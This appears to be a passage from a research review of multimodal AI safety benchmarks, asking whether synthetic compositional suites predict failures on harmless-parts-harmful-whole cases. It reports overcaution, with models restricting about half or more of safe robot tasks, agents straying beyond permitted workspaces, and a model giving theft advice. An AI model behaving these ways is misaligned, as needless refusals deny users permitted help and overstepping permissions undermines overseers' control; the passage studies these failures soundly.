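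Shah and colleagues also discuss InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. The model may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then answered a harmful one the same way. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. Without a reliable record of what the training rewarded, Shah and colleagues could not tell whether the model had learned the wrong goal or the one its feedback taught.

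## Harmful combinations of harmless parts, and whether the suites predict them

Asking how to photograph a moving train is harmless, and so is a picture of a railway line. But if the picture shows that the person asking is standing on the track, a good assistant should warn them before explaining shutter speeds. Barrios and Barrios (2026) gave this case to two small open models in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, and both explained the camera settings without mentioning the track.

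Recognising danger that comes from combining harmless parts looks like a natural use for the abilities that synthetic suites test. But a person has to decide which combinations, such as standing on a railway track, are dangerous enough to deserve a warning, whereas a program can compute whether a square is red.

### How researchers built and labelled the cases

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark in which the image and the text are each harmless but become harmful together. The researchers wrote 167 cases by hand and made 102 more with help from GPT-4o. The cases cover nine areas, including self-harm, privacy and dangerous behaviour, and the whole team had to approve each case. Two other researchers checked the handmade cases and disagreed with fewer than 2 per cent.

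Of 15 models tested on the handmade cases, 13 responded safely less than half the time, and the best, GPT-4V, did so 53 per cent of the time. Those models are now old, but the difficulty of generating cases automatically is still relevant. GPT-4o wrote 1,019 questions for 2,000 images, and only 102 passed the checks. Those 102 were also easier for some models. Gemini 1.5, for example, responded safely to 75 per cent of them, compared with 52 per cent of the handmade cases.

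SIUO has no matching safe cases, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, although SIUO also measures whether answers are useful. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes safe counterparts in its benchmark, MSSBench, which has 1,960 text-image pairs, half safe and half unsafe. In the chat part, each question appears with both a safe and an unsafe image. For example, a question about running practice appears once with a clean walkway and once with a cliff edge. A text-only baseline can therefore get no more than half of the chat pairs right. GPT-4o proposed the activities and dangerous situations, and three researchers checked the results.

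The other 760 pairs are household tasks for a robot. They are the part most like a synthetic suite. Zhou and colleagues filled templates with objects, places and states, then took most of the images from a simulator. For example, "turn on the microwave" is unsafe if there is a knife inside.

The 2024 models answered almost everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest overall, at 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It responded correctly to 98 per cent of the safe household tasks but only 13 per cent of the unsafe ones.

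*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) presents a larger benchmark of 8,187 pairs of real images and generated text. Three expert annotators labelled each image alone, each text alone and each pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" means the content refers to something harmful without encouraging it, as a history lesson might. Three labels for each of three judgements give 27 possible patterns, of which 17 occurred. For instance, an unsafe text never became safe when paired with an image.

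Later benchmarks extend the idea to other kinds of input. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) covers images that are harmless individually but harmful as a group. In *MCBench* (2026), the right label depends on an image, a sound and an utterance together.

Because these benchmarks mostly ask for free-form answers, the grading also requires judgement. According to *Think in Safety* (2025), MSSBench's grading marked some answers wrong for mentioning a risk in a safe scene, even though they also gave useful advice. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) found that automatic grading agreed with people less well on SIUO than on the paper's own benchmark. An apparent error on SIUO or MSSBench may therefore be the model's or the grader's, a problem that caption agreement doesn't have.

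### What the drop from parts to pairs shows

Palaskar and colleagues found that models were about 90 per cent accurate when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe. When the image and text were safe but the pair was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20 and 55 per cent. This table gives accuracy (%) over all patterns for three of the models:

| Model | Image alone | Text alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
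| GPT-4o | 71.8 | 79.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.2 | 80.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 69.8 | 75.2 | 60.8 |

A shortcut in which the model labels each pair according to its worse part would explain much of the first result. Such a model will be right whenever both parts and the pair are unsafe, and wrong whenever two safe parts make an unsafe pair. Bag-of-words models fail in a similar way.

However, the need to combine image and text may not be the only reason the pair is harder to judge. To label a pair, a model often has to guess what the user intends and where the annotators drew the line between borderline and unsafe. Palaskar and colleagues report that the model had judged both parts correctly in 34 per cent of its errors on pairs, and had misjudged at least one part in the rest. They take the 34 per cent as proof of a gap in cross-modal understanding, but some of those errors could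 be disagreements about the policy.

*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It has 7,405 image-text pairs, some of which test for bias, false claims or needless refusals instead of harm. For the harm cases, Gemini rewrote the image's content and the request as a single sentence. Twelve of 13 models responded more safely to the sentence than to the original pair, by up to 14 percentage points.

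When a sentence describes the whole situation, the model no longer has to interpret the image or combine it with the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded safely to 55 per cent of the image-text pairs and about 63 per cent of the sentences, so most of the failures remained. Better binding between image and text would not have fixed those.

Perception seems to matter more in simulated and generated scenes. In MSSBench's household tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62 per cent when it had to work out which fact about the scene was relevant. It scored 76 per cent when Zhou and colleagues told it what to check, such as the contents of the microwave, and 84 per cent when they also told it what was there. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models detected laboratory hazards best from a written scene record and worst from the image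 alone. The record did not say what was hazardous, so the models must have supplied that knowledge.

### An image-size shortcut, and newer models

Barrios and Barrios audited six of these safety benchmarks for shortcuts. On MSSBench's chat cases, a rule that labelled an image unsafe if its longer side exceeded 640 pixels was right 82.3 per cent of the time. Of the seven commercial models they tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 88.4 per cent. The rule probably worked because Zhou and colleagues took the safe images from an existing collection and the unsafe ones from a web search. Udandarao and colleagues had warned against this kind of mismatch between sources.

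The commercial models did not necessarily use the leak. On a corrected set of 88 safe-unsafe pairs, where the size rule is no better than guessing, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0 per cent and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 81.8, the same as on the original set. These models must have used something else, presumably the content of the images. For the household tasks, Barrios and Barrios also made a set in which the safe and unsafe scenes have identical instructions. All 14 small open models they tested scored close to chance on it.

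*VLSBench* (2024) had already found that the text in other multimodal safety benchmarks leaked information about which cases were harmful. Training models only on text was enough to make them refuse most of the harmful cases, so those cases did not test whether a model could combine text with an image.

The railway example shows another gap, between recognising a risk and acting on it. When Barrios and Barrios asked one of the two models, LFM2.5-VL-3B, to classify the scene, it gave a 70 per cent probability that the scene on the track was unsafe, and 2 per cent for a safe view from above. It could evidently tell the scenes apart, but it gave no warning when it received only the photography question. The model would get credit on a caption-agreement test for distinguishing the scenes, although this would not make the user any safer.

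Newer frontier models often make the opposite mistake. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested robot decisions using 1,632 cases made from generated video. GPT-5.6 wrote scenarios by combining options such as the type of robot, the surroundings and the hazard, and five experts reviewed the labels. A model must choose a response, such as proceeding, refusing or adding a safety constraint, then identify the risk and propose a suitable next action.

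Claude Opus 5.5 got every part right in 56 per cent of the single-image cases, and GPT-6 Astra did almost as well. Claude never agreed to a harmful request, but it placed needless restrictions on 49 per cent of the safe tasks. The benchmarks differ too much to measure progress since 2024, but a test that counted only missed hazards would now leave out many of the best models' errors.

### Why compositional ability might matter for safety

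Dangerous situations are often rare combinations of common things. Cui and colleagues generated their videos because recorded robot data contain few safety-critical events and staging them would be unsafe or impractical. Testers also can't check every combination in advance. A thousand kinds of object make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, even before accounting for where the objects are or what the robot is doing. Held-out tests could therefore give a developer some assurance about combinations that nobody has checked.

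Some hazards also depend on binding. It is safe to turn on a microwave with a potato inside and a knife on the counter, but not if the two swap places. Instructions can require binding too. To follow "throw away the newspapers but keep the letters", a robot has to attach each action to the right objects. Even simple negative instructions were hard for Hill and colleagues' agents.

But many joint hazards don't depend on binding in this sense. A model could warn about a cliff edge whenever a question about running comes with a picture of a cliff. It would sometimes warn needlessly, but it would catch the dangerous case without representing how the parts are related.

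These benchmarks also provide little evidence about how a web-trained model handles new combinations. The web contains many warnings about railway tracks, so a model may answer correctly because it has learned that specific warning.

### Why a suite might measure the wrong thing

Whether something is harmful often depends on facts and values that a scene record leaves out. A student and someone who means to hurt people may ask the same question about a chemical, with identical objects in the picture. VLSU has a borderline category because the topic alone doesn't determine the right response. When Palaskar and colleagues changed Gemini 1.5's instructions to emphasise helpfulness over harmlessness, its refusal rate fell from 62 to 10 per cent for borderline requests and from 91 to 54 per cent for unsafe ones. The new instructions seem mainly to have made the model more willing to answer, without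 making it much better at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

Other safety failures concern what a system pursues, as in goal misgeneralisation. An agent may also exceed permissions that it understands. *AcademiClaw* (2026) gives agents complex tasks set by students and scores how well they stay within the permitted workspace. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 85 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32. Both are capable models, and a difference in binding seems unlikely to explain a 53-point gap.

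Better composition can also make misuse easier, because a model that combines harmless pieces of information well can do so for someone with a harmful purpose. *CSR-Bench* reports separate scores for noticing hazards in apparently innocent requests and for withholding help with harmful ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83 per cent on noticing hazards, against 34 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, a much older and weaker model. On withholding harmful help, Gemini 3 Pro scored 41 per cent and LLaVA-1.5 scored 44. Gemini's greater ability to recognise hazards did not make it refuse more often, although the weaker model may sometimes have been safe only because it couldn't give useful instructions.

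These objections suggest that compositional ability matters most for accidents, where the user and the designer both want to avoid harm and the system has to recognise it. It matters less for deliberate misuse and for failures of goals.

### An illustrative safety suite

The following suite is an illustration, not an existing benchmark. A maintenance robot receives requests to use a tool in one of two rooms. The scene record lists the hazard in each room and whether power tools are permitted there. The designer gives each tool up to two properties, a mains lead and sparks, and writes two rules of harm: a mains lead is dangerous near water, and sparks are dangerous near sawdust or solvent vapour. The program then computes this table:

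| Tool | Water on floor | Sawdust | Solvent vapour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corded grinder (mains lead, sparks) | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Battery grinder (sparks) | safe | harmful | *held out* |
| Corded lamp (mains lead) | harmful | safe | safe |
| Hand brush (neither) | safe | safe | safe |

Training never includes a request to use the battery grinder in a room with solvent vapour. Suppose that in a test scene the workshop has water on the floor, the store contains solvent vapour, and power tools are permitted in both. The request is "Use the battery grinder in the store." The program finds the right response as follows:

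1. Power tools are permitted in the store.
2. The hazard in the store is solvent vapour.
3. The battery grinder makes sparks, and sparks are dangerous near solvent vapour.
4. The robot should not proceed.

To make a foil, the program swaps the hazards between the rooms. The same request is then safe, because the store has only water on the floor and the battery grinder has no mains lead. Both scenes contain the same parts, so a robot has to work out which hazard is in which room. A text-only baseline would score 50 per cent on these pairs. The designer could make similar foils by swapping the permissions.

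The sawdust column makes the held-out case fair by including an example where the battery grinder is unsafe. Without it, the grinder would be safe in every training example, and the robot could learn that it is always safe. A robot that treats sawdust and vapour alike, as the labels for the other three tools suggest, will get the held-out case right.

The program computes the label from rules that reflect the designer's judgement of what counts as harm. A safety engineer might object that a lamp's switch can also make sparks, so using the lamp near solvent vapour isn't safe. The rules also assume that permission never justifies taking a risk. If someone were trapped behind a jammed door and the grinder were the only way to free them, the program would still output "do not proceed", because the record has no entry for the harm caused by doing nothing.

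Existing generated suites rely on similar decisions. For *HomeSafeBench* (2025), people marked dangerous locations in 12 simulated rooms and decided which objects were flammable, electrical or unsafe for children. A program then combined the objects and locations, for example by placing paper near a stove. In *Scene Graph-Guided Generative AI Framework for Synthesizing and Evaluating Industrial Hazard Scenarios* (2025), the same scene record guides the image generator and serves as the ground truth.

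A high score on the held-out case would therefore be evidence that a robot can extend the designer's rule of harm to a new pair, but not that it can recognise a kind of harm the designer left out.

### What would have to be shown

To show that synthetic scores measure something relevant to safety, researchers would need evidence that the scores predict safety failures, and that training which changes one also changes the other.

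Prediction has to go beyond general capability, which researchers can allow for with a partial correlation. If *s* is the synthetic score, *f* the safety score and *g* a measure of general capability, it is:

(r_sf − r_sg × r_fg) ÷ √((1 − r_sg²)(1 − r_fg²))

Suppose the synthetic and safety scores have a correlation of 0.60, and general capability has a correlation of 0.80 with the synthetic score and 0.75 with the safety score. The numerator of the partial correlation, controlling for general capability, is then 0.60 − 0.80 × 0.75 = 0, so the synthetic score adds nothing to what general capability already predicts. A study would also need many models. With 17, a partial correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance, and models from one developer are not fully independent.

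The result could depend on which safety score is used. Palaskar and colleagues tested the same 17 models on VLSU and VLSBench, which are both meant to test joint understanding of images and text. Accuracy on the two has a Spearman correlation of about −0.56, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate model on VLSU, at 83 per cent, but second from last on VLSBench, at 19 per cent.

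The likely reason is that VLSBench contains only unsafe cases, so it rewards caution. About 67 per cent of VLSU's pairs count as safe in this comparison, so a model could be right that often by calling every pair safe. A synthetic suite could therefore appear to predict safety on one benchmark and danger on the other. Researchers should count missed hazards and needless refusals separately before calculating any correlation.

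A model can also respond correctly by accident. *EviSafe* (2026) tested whether models gave safe answers, cited the relevant evidence and changed their response when that evidence was removed or replaced. Across 11 runs, models often did some of these things but not others. A safety score that includes whether the response changes with the evidence would be a better target for prediction, because a model can't do well on it by refusing everything.

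Researchers could test whether binding matters for safety by giving one copy of a model extra practice at binding in artificial scenes and another copy the same amount of practice at an unrelated visual task. If it does, the first copy should improve more than the second on pairs such as the microwave with and without a knife. It should improve less on cases where the danger depends on the user's intent than on those pairs, or not at all. If the synthetic score rose but the safety results stayed the same, the model might have learned only a shortcut in the suite, or its safety failures might have other causes.

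Cui and colleagues' training results show why such an experiment must measure both kinds of error. They trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, on safety examples. On tasks shown as a sequence of images, its rate of fully correct decisions rose from 8 to 25 per cent, and it stopped accepting harmful requests. But it restricted 72 per cent of the safe tasks, up from 11 per cent, so much of the improvement may have come from greater caution.

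The safety studies described above don't compare their results with scores on suites such as ShapeWorld or gSCAN, so they don't test whether the suites predict harmful combinations. We haven't yet searched thoroughly for a study that makes this comparison, or checked whether any leading developer's 2026 system cards, the documents that accompany new models, report results on a synthetic compositional suite.

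Zhou and colleagues found that Claude made better safety decisions when they supplied the facts it had missed. This is the most relevant experimental evidence so far, and it suggests that better perception of a scene can prevent some accidents. But Claude received those facts in words, so the experiment doesn't show that practice with artificial scenes would have helped it find them on its own.
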